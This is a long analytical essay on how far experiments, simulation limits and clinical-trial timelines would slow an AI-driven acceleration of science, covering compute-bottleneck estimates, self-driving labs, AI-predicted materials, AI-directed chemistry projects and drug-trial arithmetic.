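Epoch AI, a research organization that follows trends in AI, argued that this might stop the process early. It said it knew of no good estimate for AI research, so it used economists' estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing, which was 0.7 (a ρ of about −0.4). Epoch concluded that with this value, an explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. With equal weights, the formula caps progress in AI software at about six times its present speed.

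Davidson's note is a reply to this argument. Forethought, the institute that published it, labels it a rough research note, but it covers more ground than any other reply. Some of his objections apply to any use of such estimates:

- Economists usually measure what happens when the ratio of workers to machines changes by a factor of about two. An intelligence explosion would change the ratio of thinking to computing power by many factors of ten, a range in which nobody has tested the formula.
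- Estimates over longer periods tend to give a higher ρ, perhaps because firms need time to reorganize around whatever has become plentiful. Fast-thinking AI might reorganize research in days or weeks.
- The data are about having more workers, and say nothing about smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best in the company.

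Others are specific to AI research. Davidson points out that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given kind, so the supply of experiments isn't fixed. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models count. Davidson responds that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the world could run fewer of these experiments, since the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of computing power. He also thinks researchers could choose whichever route to better AI needs the least computing power.

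He finds a cap below 10 implausible, which rules out Epoch's value and most others in the economic literature, and settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0. He bases this judgement on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help. He adds that values in this range make little difference in the early stages of an explosion, but this understates their effect. With a thousand times as much thinking and equal weights, research becomes 32 times faster if ρ is 0 but only 10 times faster if it is −0.2.

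Davidson gave a 10–40% chance that algorithms would improve at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. Later, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in under a year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. The later forecast requires less progress, so it doesn't necessarily mean that Davidson has become more optimistic.

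### Attempts to measure it

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate the elasticity directly. It uses 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to examine how computing power per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. If companies switch heavily to whichever input gets cheaper, the two are good substitutes.

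The first version of the estimate counts raw computing power and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that thinking could easily replace computing power and there would be no cap on the speed-up. The second version allows experiments to need more computing power as the largest models grow. It gives −0.10, an impossible value that is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments. The first result also depends on how the price of computing is calculated. A different method lowered it to 0.89, which would make thinking and computing power complements rather than substitutes.

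The data on experiments are the weakest part. Whitfill and Wu assume that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this practically fixes the number of large experiments in advance. By contrast, another estimate for OpenAI in the same year is that 90% of its research and development computing went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Different definitions may explain some of the gap, but it is too large to ignore.

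The 90% estimate appears in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a survey of the evidence by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), who include both Whitfill and Wu. They call the 2025 findings inconclusive and think the shape of the research function is unclear. They propose measuring the strength of the whole feedback loop instead. By their rough calculation, each one-point rise in AI capabilities on an index compiled by Epoch has to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating on its own. Since coding agents arrived, each point has raised productivity by about 9%, though there are signs that this gain is rising. This method doesn't require knowing ρ today, but a bottleneck could still weaken the loop later.

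*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), the most recent calibration, uses an elasticity of 0.61 between research tasks, with a range from 0 to 0.83. Tadepalli took the 0.61 from an economic model built by Epoch rather than measuring it anew. An intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations, though he warns against reading that as a probability. Uncertainty about the elasticity accounts for only 2% of the uncertainty in the result. In his model, AI keeps taking over more tasks, usually fast enough to overcome the bottleneck. But he deliberately leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so the 2% figure doesn't settle the argument between Epoch and Davidson.

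An experiment could do better than any of these. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they achieve.

None of these values transfers easily to the rest of science. Manufacturing data describe machines replacing workers on a production line, which differs from thought replacing experiments. Davidson's best replies depend on better software reducing the compute that AI experiments need, but a better algorithm doesn't make a mouse age faster. His more general points, about reorganizing work and choosing the easiest route, apply elsewhere. It seems reasonable to expect ρ to be lower in biology than in AI research, but how much lower is a guess. It can also vary within one project. In fusion, calculation may replace some experiments on the hot gas more easily than it can replace years of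 testing how radiation damages a wall.

### Two common errors

The share of research that faster thinking can speed up, p, should be measured in elapsed time, though it is easy to count hours of work instead. Suppose a team spends 800 hours thinking and 200 hours at the laboratory bench over a year. Thinking takes up 80% of the working hours, which would imply a limit of a fivefold speed-up. But the experiment has to run for nine months, and the team does most of its thinking during that time. Thinking faster while the experiment runs wouldn't finish the project any sooner. Only the other three months depend on how fast people think, so p is 25% and the limit is a 1.33-fold speed-up.

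Shares of spending cause the same confusion, because a long wait may cost almost nothing. Tadepalli measures the automated share of research in work-hours, which suits his question about how much human labour AI can replace, but we can't use that share as p to estimate how long a project takes.

The other error is to assume that today's split between thinking and experiments will last. Laboratories chose it when thinking was expensive. If thinking becomes almost free, they can spend months of it to avoid a single experiment, and p measured today would understate what AI can do. Today's p could also overstate it. Benjamin Jones notes that new research tools can create new tasks for people, and a field may run out of problems that thought alone can solve and be left with those that need experiments.

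The split also changes as soon as AI starts to help. In the project where thinking takes 80% of the time, making thinking ten times as fast reduces its share to about 29%. Halving the time spent on everything else would then make the project 5.6 times as fast as it was originally, while infinitely fast thinking alone would make it only 5 times as fast.

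## How far better reasoning, simulation and robot laboratories can save experiments

Experiments may limit the pace of research, but a better reasoner might need fewer of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue this in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They accept that minds thinking a thousand times faster than people wouldn't produce technology a thousand times faster. But they expect such minds to recognize that waiting for results is the main obstacle and to reduce the wait by finding answers in old data, replacing slow tests with fast ones, running many tests together or building better instruments.

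The Human Genome Project is a fair example of people removing a bottleneck. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget because its methods and equipment kept improving, and most of the mapping happened in the last two years. But the project still took thirteen years, and part of the improvement came from sequencing machines that people first had to invent and build.

### Getting more out of existing data

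The strongest historical example on the site is Einstein's general theory of relativity. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the theory went eight years without a test on new data, until astronomers photographed the 1919 solar eclipse and found that the Sun bends starlight as predicted. They think the delay held up no real progress, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit and a careful thinker could see from this that it was right.

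The figure of eight years is doubtful, because Einstein completed the theory in November 1915, three and a half years before the eclipse. The eclipse came eight years after his 1911 prediction of how far starlight would bend, which was half the correct value. He found the correct value in 1915 by further reasoning, without a new measurement, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares. But anyone who had trusted his reasoning in 1911 would have believed the wrong value for four years.

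Mercury's orbit was good evidence for general relativity. It turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and general relativity gives this figure without any adjustable constant. But a cloud of dust near the Sun, a slight change to Newton's law or an unseen planet could also be made to fit it. The planet was a sensible guess, because in 1846 Urbain Le Verrier had explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and astronomers then found Neptune. He later used the same reasoning for Mercury, and astronomers learned by looking that this second planet doesn't exist.

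People also remember relativity because it succeeded. In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed an elegant theory that united three of the four known forces and fitted the existing data. It predicted that protons decay, but large underground detectors in the 1980s found no decay at the predicted rate. A superintelligence would presumably be better than physicists at telling such theories from true ones, but we can't estimate how much better from a list of famous successes.

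Existing data can answer a question only if rival answers make different predictions about something already measured. In the ageing example, genetic and medical records could help choose which process in the body a drug should target, but they contain no data on how people respond to a drug that doesn't exist yet.

### Choosing the next experiment

When new measurements are necessary, the choice of experiment matters a great deal. Statisticians score a possible experiment by its expected information gain, which is the uncertainty before it minus the average uncertainty expected after it. They usually measure uncertainty by entropy:

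H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible explanation. A thousand equally likely explanations have an entropy of about 10 bits, and a yes/no test supplies at most one bit. Testing the explanations one by one takes about 500 tests on average, but a researcher who can design each test to rule out half of the remaining explanations needs only ten. No intelligence can reliably find the right explanation with fewer tests unless it already has reason to favour some explanations or can use tests with more than two outcomes.

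Laboratories that let software choose their experiments mostly use Bayesian optimization. The software fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to predict the outcome of every untried recipe, with a margin of uncertainty. It then picks a recipe whose predicted outcome is good, or uncertain enough to be worth testing, and updates the model with the result. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies of such systems. The median reported reduction in the number of experiments needed to reach a given result was sixfold, with a range from 1.3-fold to 100-fold.

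Most of these studies compared the software with choosing experiments at random, which is a weak baseline. Many also replayed old data instead of running new experiments. The few comparisons with people are more useful. In one, 50 expert chemists worked on improving the yield of a reaction with ten adjustable variables, and the software was used on the same problem. The chemists were ahead for the first five experiments, but the software was ahead by the fifteenth. Within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. In a much simpler problem with one variable, the software needed ten trials and the experts needed 13 or 14.

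### Running experiments in parallel

How long experiments take depends on whether they can run at the same time, as well as on how many are needed. Suppose that one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium and a test takes a day. Testing one compound a day could take almost three years. Testing a mixture of half the compounds, keeping the half that must contain the right one and repeating takes ten days. Testing ten mixtures at the same time can find it in one day. Each compound gets a ten-digit binary number and goes into the first mixture if its first digit is 1, the second if its second digit is 1, and so on. The mixtures that kill the bacterium then show which digits of the right compound's number are 1. This is the kind of complicated combined test that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, and it works if the compounds don't interfere with one another and remain strong enough when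 diluted.

A laboratory with 1,000 dishes could also finish in a day by testing every compound separately. Clever design saves dishes here, but both methods take as long as the test itself, whether that is a day or a year. To estimate latency, we therefore need to count the rounds of experiments, where each round has to wait for the results of the one before. Ten rounds of three months take two and a half years. A better reasoner might need only three rounds, or nine months, but it would still need at least one round.

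Robots shorten each round of experiments a little and raise throughput a lot. A machine that works all 168 hours of the week does about four times as much as one that runs for a 40-hour working week. But robots don't make cells grow faster. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty notes that *E. coli* bacteria divide about every 20 minutes at best and human cells about once a day, and that the routine job of copying DNA and inserting it into cells takes up to a week. Biologists can sometimes choose a faster organism, such as a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes, but not when the question is about human cells.

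Automating laboratory work is also difficult. The R&D World article *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop* describes a system that turns a scientist's instructions into commands for a laboratory robot. The robot fully carried out two of five test experiments.

### When simulation can replace measurement

Simulation can replace an experiment only when researchers know the equations that govern the system, a computer can solve them accurately enough in a reasonable time, and real measurements show where the solutions can be trusted. For example, the United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992 and relies on simulation to maintain its arsenal. Its programmers can check their models against data from more than 1,000 earlier explosions.

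Chemistry often fails the second condition. Physicists know the equations for electrons and nuclei, but the computation needed to solve them exactly can grow exponentially with the number of particles. In general, describing 50 particles that each have two states takes about 10^15 numbers, and describing 300 takes more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. Chemists therefore use approximations and check their accuracy against experiments. A superintelligence might find much better approximations, but it would still need a way to check them.

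AlphaFold, the protein-structure program from Google DeepMind, avoided this calculation by learning from about 170,000 structures that biologists had measured over some fifty years, and from the sequences of many related proteins. The problem also suited this approach because the input is a string of letters, the output is usually one shape, and a regular competition tested predictions against structures that were not yet public. Hassabis has described the result as a billion years of doctoral research done in one year. That figure includes measurements that nobody would ever have made for most proteins, so it is a poor measure of how far biology advanced.

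A whole cell is much harder to model. McCarty writes that biologists largely can't predict whether a plant gene will make a working protein in *E. coli*, even though it is the best-studied microbe. Hundreds of its roughly 4,400 protein-coding genes have unknown functions, and most methods capture only some of a cell's molecules at a single moment. In mice, the effect of removing a single gene can be hard to predict. When scientists deleted the gene Akt1, about 40% of the animals died soon after birth and the rest seemed normal. A model of the whole body would have to capture interactions among many kinds of cell over decades, and there is no set of correct answers to train it on.

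Simulation can plausibly replace some experimental reactors in fusion research, because physicists know the equations of the hot gas and have measurements from existing machines. A power station would still run under conditions outside the range of those measurements. Nobody has equivalent equations or data for ageing.

### What independent tests found about AI-predicted materials

Predictions of new materials are a good test of simulation because any lab with a furnace can check them. Three large databases each list about 100,000 compounds that should be stable according to approximate quantum calculations. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to make 34 of them by melting the elements together.

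Eight of the 34 formed an ordered crystal with the intended composition. Three of those were already in the literature, and only three were wholly new compounds. In many of the failures, atoms that should have had fixed places were mixed at random. The databases describe perfectly ordered crystals at absolute zero, but heat favours disorder. Of the 31 targets that appear in more than one database, 14 are listed as stable in one and unstable in another.

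The results also suggest that choosing targets more carefully could help. Eleven targets had a low predicted risk of disorder, were stable according to one particular database and had a structure that was stable against atomic vibrations. Eight of these formed, and none of the other 23 did. The team derived this filter from the same 34 results, so it needs testing on new ones. Di Gianluca and colleagues also cite an earlier group that made 15 of its 16 predicted compounds, all from a chemical family that chemists understand well.

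AI that invents structures from scratch has a similar problem. In *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals* (2025), up to 95% of one model's designs were new when it moved far from known materials, but at most 1% of those were stable. In *Guided Diffusion for the Discovery of New Superconductors* (2025), researchers made samples from AI-generated designs, but the samples matched disordered alloys or known compounds better than the intended structures.

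The best-known robot laboratory for materials, A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, ran 21 experiments a day for 17 days and reported 41 new compounds from 58 attempts, according to Chemistry World. Outside chemists examined its products in *Challenges in high-throughput inorganic material prediction and autonomous synthesis* and concluded that none was new. They blamed unreliable automatic analysis of the X-ray measurements and a failure to account for disorder in the crystal structures. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues have since explained that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, and they now claim 36 successes instead of 41. The robots worked quickly, but other people took much longer to establish what the robots had made.

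### Language models that direct laboratories

Since 2025, companies have put general-purpose AI models in charge of choosing experiments.

| Project | Experiments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with Ginkgo Bioworks | About 36,000 mixtures in six months | A test protein cost $422 per gram to make, against a published $698 |
| GPT-5.4 with Molecule.one | 10,080 reactions in two rounds | Average yield of a reaction used in drug research rose from 16.6% to 25.2% |
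| Gemini 4 Argon with Molecule.one | 384 experiments, then 96, then 7 | A new reaction worked in 37 of the 96 and 6 of the 7 |

Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe the first project, which made protein in mixtures containing extract from broken-up bacteria. Over six rounds, GPT-5 designed the mixtures, robots prepared and measured them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. Halfway through, the staff improved the DNA and the extract, and gave the model internet access and the paper reporting the previous record. Nobody can tell how much of the 40% saving came from the AI, because the comparison was with a published figure rather than a human team in the same laboratory.

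The project took six months, but its six rounds of incubation, usually 20 hours each, would take about five days if all the plates in each round ran together. Preparation, queues, deliveries and changes of plan took up most of the remaining time. More equipment or better organization could shorten all of these, so laboratories like this one could work much faster before incubation time became the limit.

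In the second project, people wrote the prompts, corrected some procedures and approved the experiments, according to R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*. Chemists then repeated the reaction by hand for 14 pairs of ingredients and got better yields for 11, which makes the result more convincing.

The third project, in October 2026, went from an open-ended request to a working reaction in a month. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* reports that the AI took three days to propose removing a single nitrogen atom from a molecule and joining two common building blocks. Almost all of the first 384 experiments failed because two of the ingredients reacted badly with each other, which neither the chemists nor the AI had foreseen. According to *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, the AI planned those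 experiments in 30 minutes but the analysed results came eight days later, so even an instant plan would hardly have shortened that round.

### Drug candidates up to the start of human trials

AI has shortened drug design more clearly than drug testing. Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to find and design drugs, says its 22 candidates from 2021 to 2024 took an average of 13 months to reach the point where safety studies for human trials could begin, and that it made only about 70 molecules for each. It puts the usual time at two and a half to four years. These are the company's own figures, and it chose its own targets, but they suggest this stage is now two to four times as fast. Its best-known candidate, a drug for lung scarring, took about another year to reach its first human volunteers.

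Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, argues that most biomedical projects are held up by things like grants, ethics approval, mouse breeding and peer review. If reading and forming hypotheses take only 5% of a project's time, then by Amdahl's law, speeding them up can save at most 5%. Blekhman's best example is Capable, a start-up that says it can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. It did this mainly by building its own animal facility, getting procedures approved in advance and keeping vets on standby.

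The laboratory can also change what gets tested. Robin, an AI system from the non-profit FutureHouse, proposed a treatment for a common cause of blindness. A commenter on Blekhman's essay points out that Robin had specified fresh retinal cells and material from the eye, but the laboratory used a standard cell line and beads because they were quicker to get.

### Mathematics, and the risk of too many papers

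In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from one unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, and OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. Mathematics needs no laboratory experiments, and computers can check Lean proofs quickly, but people still have to decide whether a theorem matters and whether its formal version matches what they intended.

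In most other sciences, 722 good ideas would have to wait to be tested. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, an AI system produced 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids in yeast, and the researchers pursued only those about five of the amino acids, according to The Brighter Side's *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments*.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn in *Could AI Slow Science?* that a flood of papers might even slow a field down. One reason is that scientists in a crowded field fall back on papers that are already famous, so unusual ideas get lost. AI also makes it easy to produce results without understanding them. They found that errors in the use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. They also worry that AI could make a wrong theory more accurate without replacing it. Geologists, for example, would not have arrived at plate tectonics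 through any amount of extra work on how the Earth cooled.

This is a serious objection to giving present scientists a tool that writes papers. It applies less to superintelligent researchers, who could read everything, repeat every calculation and ignore the pressure to publish. But wherever people must understand a result before they fund or permit the next step, their attention would still limit the pace.

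### From present systems to superintelligence

These figures could understate the possible savings. The sixfold saving in experiments comes mostly from statistical software with no knowledge of chemistry, and a superintelligence would start with far better guesses. The figures could also overstate the savings, because researchers chose tasks with short experiments, a few adjustable variables and a machine-readable score, and most of science is not like that.

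The failures are also inconclusive, because more intelligence would have prevented only some of them. A better chemist might have predicted that the two ingredients in the October project would clash. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs FutureHouse, on a project that failed because a chemical was leaching out of a rubber gasket and disrupting a reaction. His laboratory took six months to discover this. A superintelligence might have suspected the gasket much sooner, but somebody would still have had to examine the dish.

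A more direct test would be to train an AI only on research published by some past date and ask it to predict the results of later experiments. Scientists could have skipped any experiment whose result it predicted confidently and correctly. The share of such experiments in each field, and whether it rises as models improve, would show how far reasoning can replace measurement.

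## Time that biology and medicine cannot skip

However good the reasoning behind a drug, researchers have to confirm it in living bodies. That takes years, partly because cells divide, mice age and scars spread through a lung at speeds that planning doesn't change. Researchers also need time to raise money, recruit patients, open hospital sites and ship supplies. The rules also require ethics approvals and a regulator's review, which add further delay.

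We can find the shortest time for a medical result by listing the steps, splitting the length of each among these three causes, and adding up the organism's share of the steps that must happen in sequence. The 12 to 18 months that Blekhman allows between applying for a grant and receiving it are due entirely to organisation. He also mentions mouse disease models that give no useful results until the mice are old, a delay due to the organism.

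### The pace of cells, mice and patients

| Process | Typical time |
|---|---|
| *E. coli* divides | 20 minutes |
| A human cell divides | about a day |
| Copying a gene and putting it into cells | up to a week |
| Making a test batch of protein | hours in cell extract, days in bacteria, about a week in mammalian cells |
| One mouse generation | about 3 months |
| A mouse's life | about 2½ years |
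| A transplanted tumour in a mouse grows large enough to treat | 1 to 4 weeks |
| A solid tumour in a patient doubles in volume | often 3 to 6 months |
| Follow-up in trials against heart attacks and strokes | 2 to 5 years |
| Follow-up in dementia trials | 1½ years in early patients, 4 or more for prevention |
| Follow-up for ageing | 6 years in the best-known plan, decades for the full lifespan |

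Researchers can sometimes avoid part of the wait. In 2009 three American laboratories reported that the drug rapamycin lengthened the lives of mice that began taking it at 20 months old, roughly equivalent to age 60 in a person. Starting with old mice took much less time than following them from birth would have. Tumours in mice grow fast because laboratories choose fast-growing cells, and this may be one reason the tumours predict results in patients poorly. A human tumour needs about 30 doublings to grow from one cell to a centimetre across. At 100 days per doubling, that takes about eight years, so a trial of a drug to prevent cancer has to be long.

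Recent trials for slow diseases have taken years. The trial showing that the weight-loss drug semaglutide prevents heart attacks and strokes followed 17,604 people for an average of 40 months. Another trial tested the antibody solanezumab for four and a half years in 1,169 healthy older people whose brains had early signs of Alzheimer's disease, and found no benefit.

### How long trials take and how often drugs succeed

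A drug normally goes through three phases of human trials. Phase I tests safety and dose in a few dozen people, Phase II tests for signs of benefit in up to a few hundred, and Phase III is meant to confirm the benefit in hundreds or thousands. *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), by the trade group BIO and its partners, reports the length and success rate of each phase.

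| Stage | Average length (years) | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 2.3 | 52% |
| Phase II | 3.6 | 29% |
| Phase III | 3.3 | 58% |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 | 91% |
| Whole path | 10.5 | 7.9% |

At these rates, companies start human trials of about 13 drugs for every one that reaches the market. If AI raised the overall success rate to 80%, the same trials would produce ten times as many drugs, but each would still take 10.5 years.

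More drug candidates at today's quality would achieve less. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz says in *Uneven Frontiers* that the number of candidates roughly doubled over the past decade, while US approvals stayed at around 50 a year. It concludes that trials and development are the bottleneck. That is plausible, but approvals could also have stayed flat because the extra candidates were worse.

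### Why some trials need thousands of people

Many large trials compare how often something bad happens, such as a heart attack, in two equal groups. Their statistical strength depends on the number of these events, not directly on the number of patients:

events needed ≈ 42 / (ln HR)²

HR is the hazard ratio, the risk per year with the drug divided by the risk without it. The 42 comes from 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)², where 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% and 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real effect. The time needed to collect the events is:

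years of follow-up ≈ events needed / (patients × average yearly event rate)

Suppose 2% of untreated patients have a heart attack each year.

| Effect of the drug | Events needed | Time with 10,000 patients | Time with 100,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the risk | about 90 | 7 months | 3 weeks |
| Cuts the risk by a fifth | about 840 | 4.7 years | 6 months |
| Cuts the risk by a tenth | about 3,800 | 20 years | 2 years |

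The size of a drug's effect matters most to how long a trial takes. A trial of a drug that halves the risk needs less than a fortieth as many events as a trial of one that cuts the risk by a tenth. Enrolling ten times as many patients would also cut the time to a tenth, at least in theory.

But the formula assumes that the drug works from the first day. A drug that slowly clears fat from arteries would have hardly any benefit after three weeks, however many patients were in the trial. A trial must therefore last at least as long as it takes to collect enough events or for the drug to change the body, whichever is longer.

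Testing for side effects has a similar limit, because adding patients reveals rarer harms but not harms that take years to appear. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, its true rate is probably below one in 1,000, and with 30,000 patients that bound would fall to one in 10,000. Doctors gave diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, to pregnant women from the 1940s to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 physicians in Boston linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in those women's daughters. The daughters were by then in their teens or early twenties, so a trial that stopped after five years would have missed the cancer even with ten million women enrolled.

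### The Covid-19 vaccine by date

The vaccine from Moderna, an American company, shows how quickly medicine can move when nearly everything favours speed.

| Date in 2020 | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | The genome of the virus becomes public | |
| 13 January | Moderna and US government scientists settle the vaccine's design | 2 |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives an injection | 63 |
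| 27 July | Phase III begins, with about 30,000 people | 133 |
| 16 November | First Phase III result: 90 cases with placebo, 5 with the vaccine | 112 |
| 18 December | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises emergency use | 32 |

Design took two of the 342 days, so even an instant design would have shortened the timeline by less than 1%. Those two days don't count the earlier research the design relied on. Scientists had worked on messenger RNA for decades and had learned from a related virus, MERS, how to hold the key protein in the right shape.

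The testing was fast partly because governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, companies planned the next phase while the last was still running, and tens of thousands of people volunteered within three months. This removed organisational delays. It also helped that symptoms appear within days of infection and that the virus was spreading quickly. The vaccine prevented about 94% of cases, so fewer than 200 cases were enough to show that it worked. If the virus had been a tenth as common, the same trial would have needed about ten times as long to collect that many cases.

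Amodei uses this vaccine as evidence that trials go fast when a drug works well. His figure of nine months matches the time from the first injection to authorisation, and he argues that about two months would have been justified. That would have been very tight, because the doses were 28 days apart and the trial counted cases from 14 days after the second dose. Those 42 days would have left less than three weeks to count infections. Only a far larger trial, the deliberate infection of volunteers or a decision based on antibody levels could have met his schedule.

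The trial also missed a side effect. In 2021, within months of the start of mass vaccination, doctors found that messenger-RNA vaccines occasionally cause inflammation of the heart, mostly in young men and usually within days of the second dose. At a few dozen cases per million doses in that group, it was too rare to detect in a trial with 15,000 vaccinated people. Detecting it required vaccinating many more people, and following the same people for longer would not have helped.

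### Rentosertib, a drug from AI in human trials

Rentosertib is Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars and stiffens the lungs and kills half of patients within about two to four years of diagnosis. Existing drugs only slow the disease. Rentosertib blocks a protein called TNIK, which AI software identified as a target in 2019. Generative AI then designed the drug molecule.

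*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes the first test of the drug in patients, a phase 2a trial (a small, early Phase II). The trial ran in China with 71 patients. For 12 weeks, 17 took a placebo and three groups of 18 took different doses. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what.

The trial mainly tested safety. Between 72% and 83% of patients in each drug group had at least one adverse event, compared with 71% on placebo. The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers* adds that seven patients stopped treatment because of liver damage, four of whom were also taking an existing lung drug.

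The encouraging result was in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98 ml in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20 ml with placebo. The 95% confidence intervals for the change were 11 to 186 ml with the drug and −116 to 76 ml with placebo. A rough calculation from these intervals puts the difference at about 119 ml, with a range from slightly below zero to about 250 ml. The drug may well work, but 35 patients over 12 weeks can't establish that, and testing three doses gave three chances of a good result by luck.

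Insilico skipped the usual larger Phase II trial in China, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. In July 2026, the company announced the start of a Phase III trial in which 320 patients will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks (Insilico Medicine, 2026). *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) gives the company's planned schedule, but it dates the first patient's enrollment to September 2025, evidently a mistake for 2026.

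| Step | Planned dates | Months | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruit 320 patients | September 2026 to November 2028 | 26 | Organisation |
| Treat the last patient for 52 weeks | to November 2029 | 12 | The disease |
| Analyse the results and apply | to March 2030 | 4 | Organisation |
| Regulator's decision | to September 2030 | 6 | Rules |

The disease itself determines only 12 of the 48 months. Recruitment is the slowest step, with about 50 hospitals each finding one patient every four months. With ten times as many hospitals, recruitment might take less than three months, if enough patients were willing. If analysis and review were also quick, the whole process would take about a year and a half instead of four years.

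The 12 months are harder to reduce. Chemists developed nintedanib, an older drug for the same disease, without AI, and its Phase III trials also had 52 weeks of treatment (Wuyts, Kolb and colleagues, 2016, *First Data on Efficacy and Safety of Nintedanib*). Alex Zhavoronkov, who runs Insilico, told reporters that once a drug candidate is ready, "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

### Would better drugs mean faster trials?

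Amodei bases his timetable of about a year per drug on the view that most trials are slow because they test drugs that barely work, such as cancer drugs that add a few months of life. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he again suggested one-year trials.

In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (Asimov Press), Teslo replies that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. She is a geneticist and co-founder of a project to make clinical trials easier to run. Her best example is osteoporosis, in which bones become brittle. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and tests on them predict the effects of drugs so well that 84% of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, against 58% for all diseases. Yet the trials enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion, because fractures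 are uncommon and researchers have to wait for them. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage trials.

Teslo is right that confidence in a drug doesn't shorten its trial, but a large effect does, and Amodei's argument mostly depends on effect size. A trial of a drug that cuts fractures by 20% compared with existing treatment needs to record about 840 fractures, while a trial of one that cuts them by 80% needs fewer than 20. Bone renewal, which takes several months at any one spot, would then limit how short the trial could be. A trial of about a year seems possible for such a drug, but Amodei gives no evidence that drugs this powerful can be found for most diseases.

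Her other objection, which is harder to answer, is that AI learns to design better drugs from data from human trials, so it can improve no faster than those trials allow. A reader commenting at Asimov Press counters that today's slow feedback matters little if far more capable AI finds new ways to test drugs. It might, for instance, grow human tissues that respond as patients do. But researchers would first have to check the new tests against results in patients.

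Trial length also influences which drugs companies develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study in which blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money than solid tumours. Regulators accept early measurements in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumours. If AI made drugs cheaper to design but trials stayed as they are, companies might therefore develop many more drugs for diseases with short trials and few for ageing.

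### Early measurements in place of slow outcomes

A surrogate endpoint is an early measurement that stands in for the slow outcome patients care about. It must predict who will fall ill, and when a drug improves it, patients must also do better by a predictable amount.

The amount of HIV in the blood meets this standard. In trials during the 1990s, the drugs that lowered it most also prevented the most illness and death. The FDA began to accept 24 weeks of results for early approval and 48 weeks for full approval, instead of waiting for patients to develop AIDS. Deaths from AIDS in the United States fell by nearly half between 1996 and 1997, as combinations of these drugs came into use.

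HDL, the "good" cholesterol, failed the same test. People with more of it have fewer heart attacks, and Pfizer's drug torcetrapib raised it by 72%. In a trial of about 15,000 patients, 93 people taking torcetrapib died, against 59 in the comparison group, and Pfizer abandoned the drug in 2006. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure and disturbed hormones, and measuring HDL could not reveal either effect.

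Measurements of biological age have not yet been shown to be a reliable substitute for survival in drug trials. A proteomic ageing clock, for example, is a statistical model that estimates a person's age, or risk of dying, from the proteins in a blood sample. The Next Web reports that these clocks predict death and common diseases of old age in large populations. However, nobody has shown that people live longer when a drug lowers their score.

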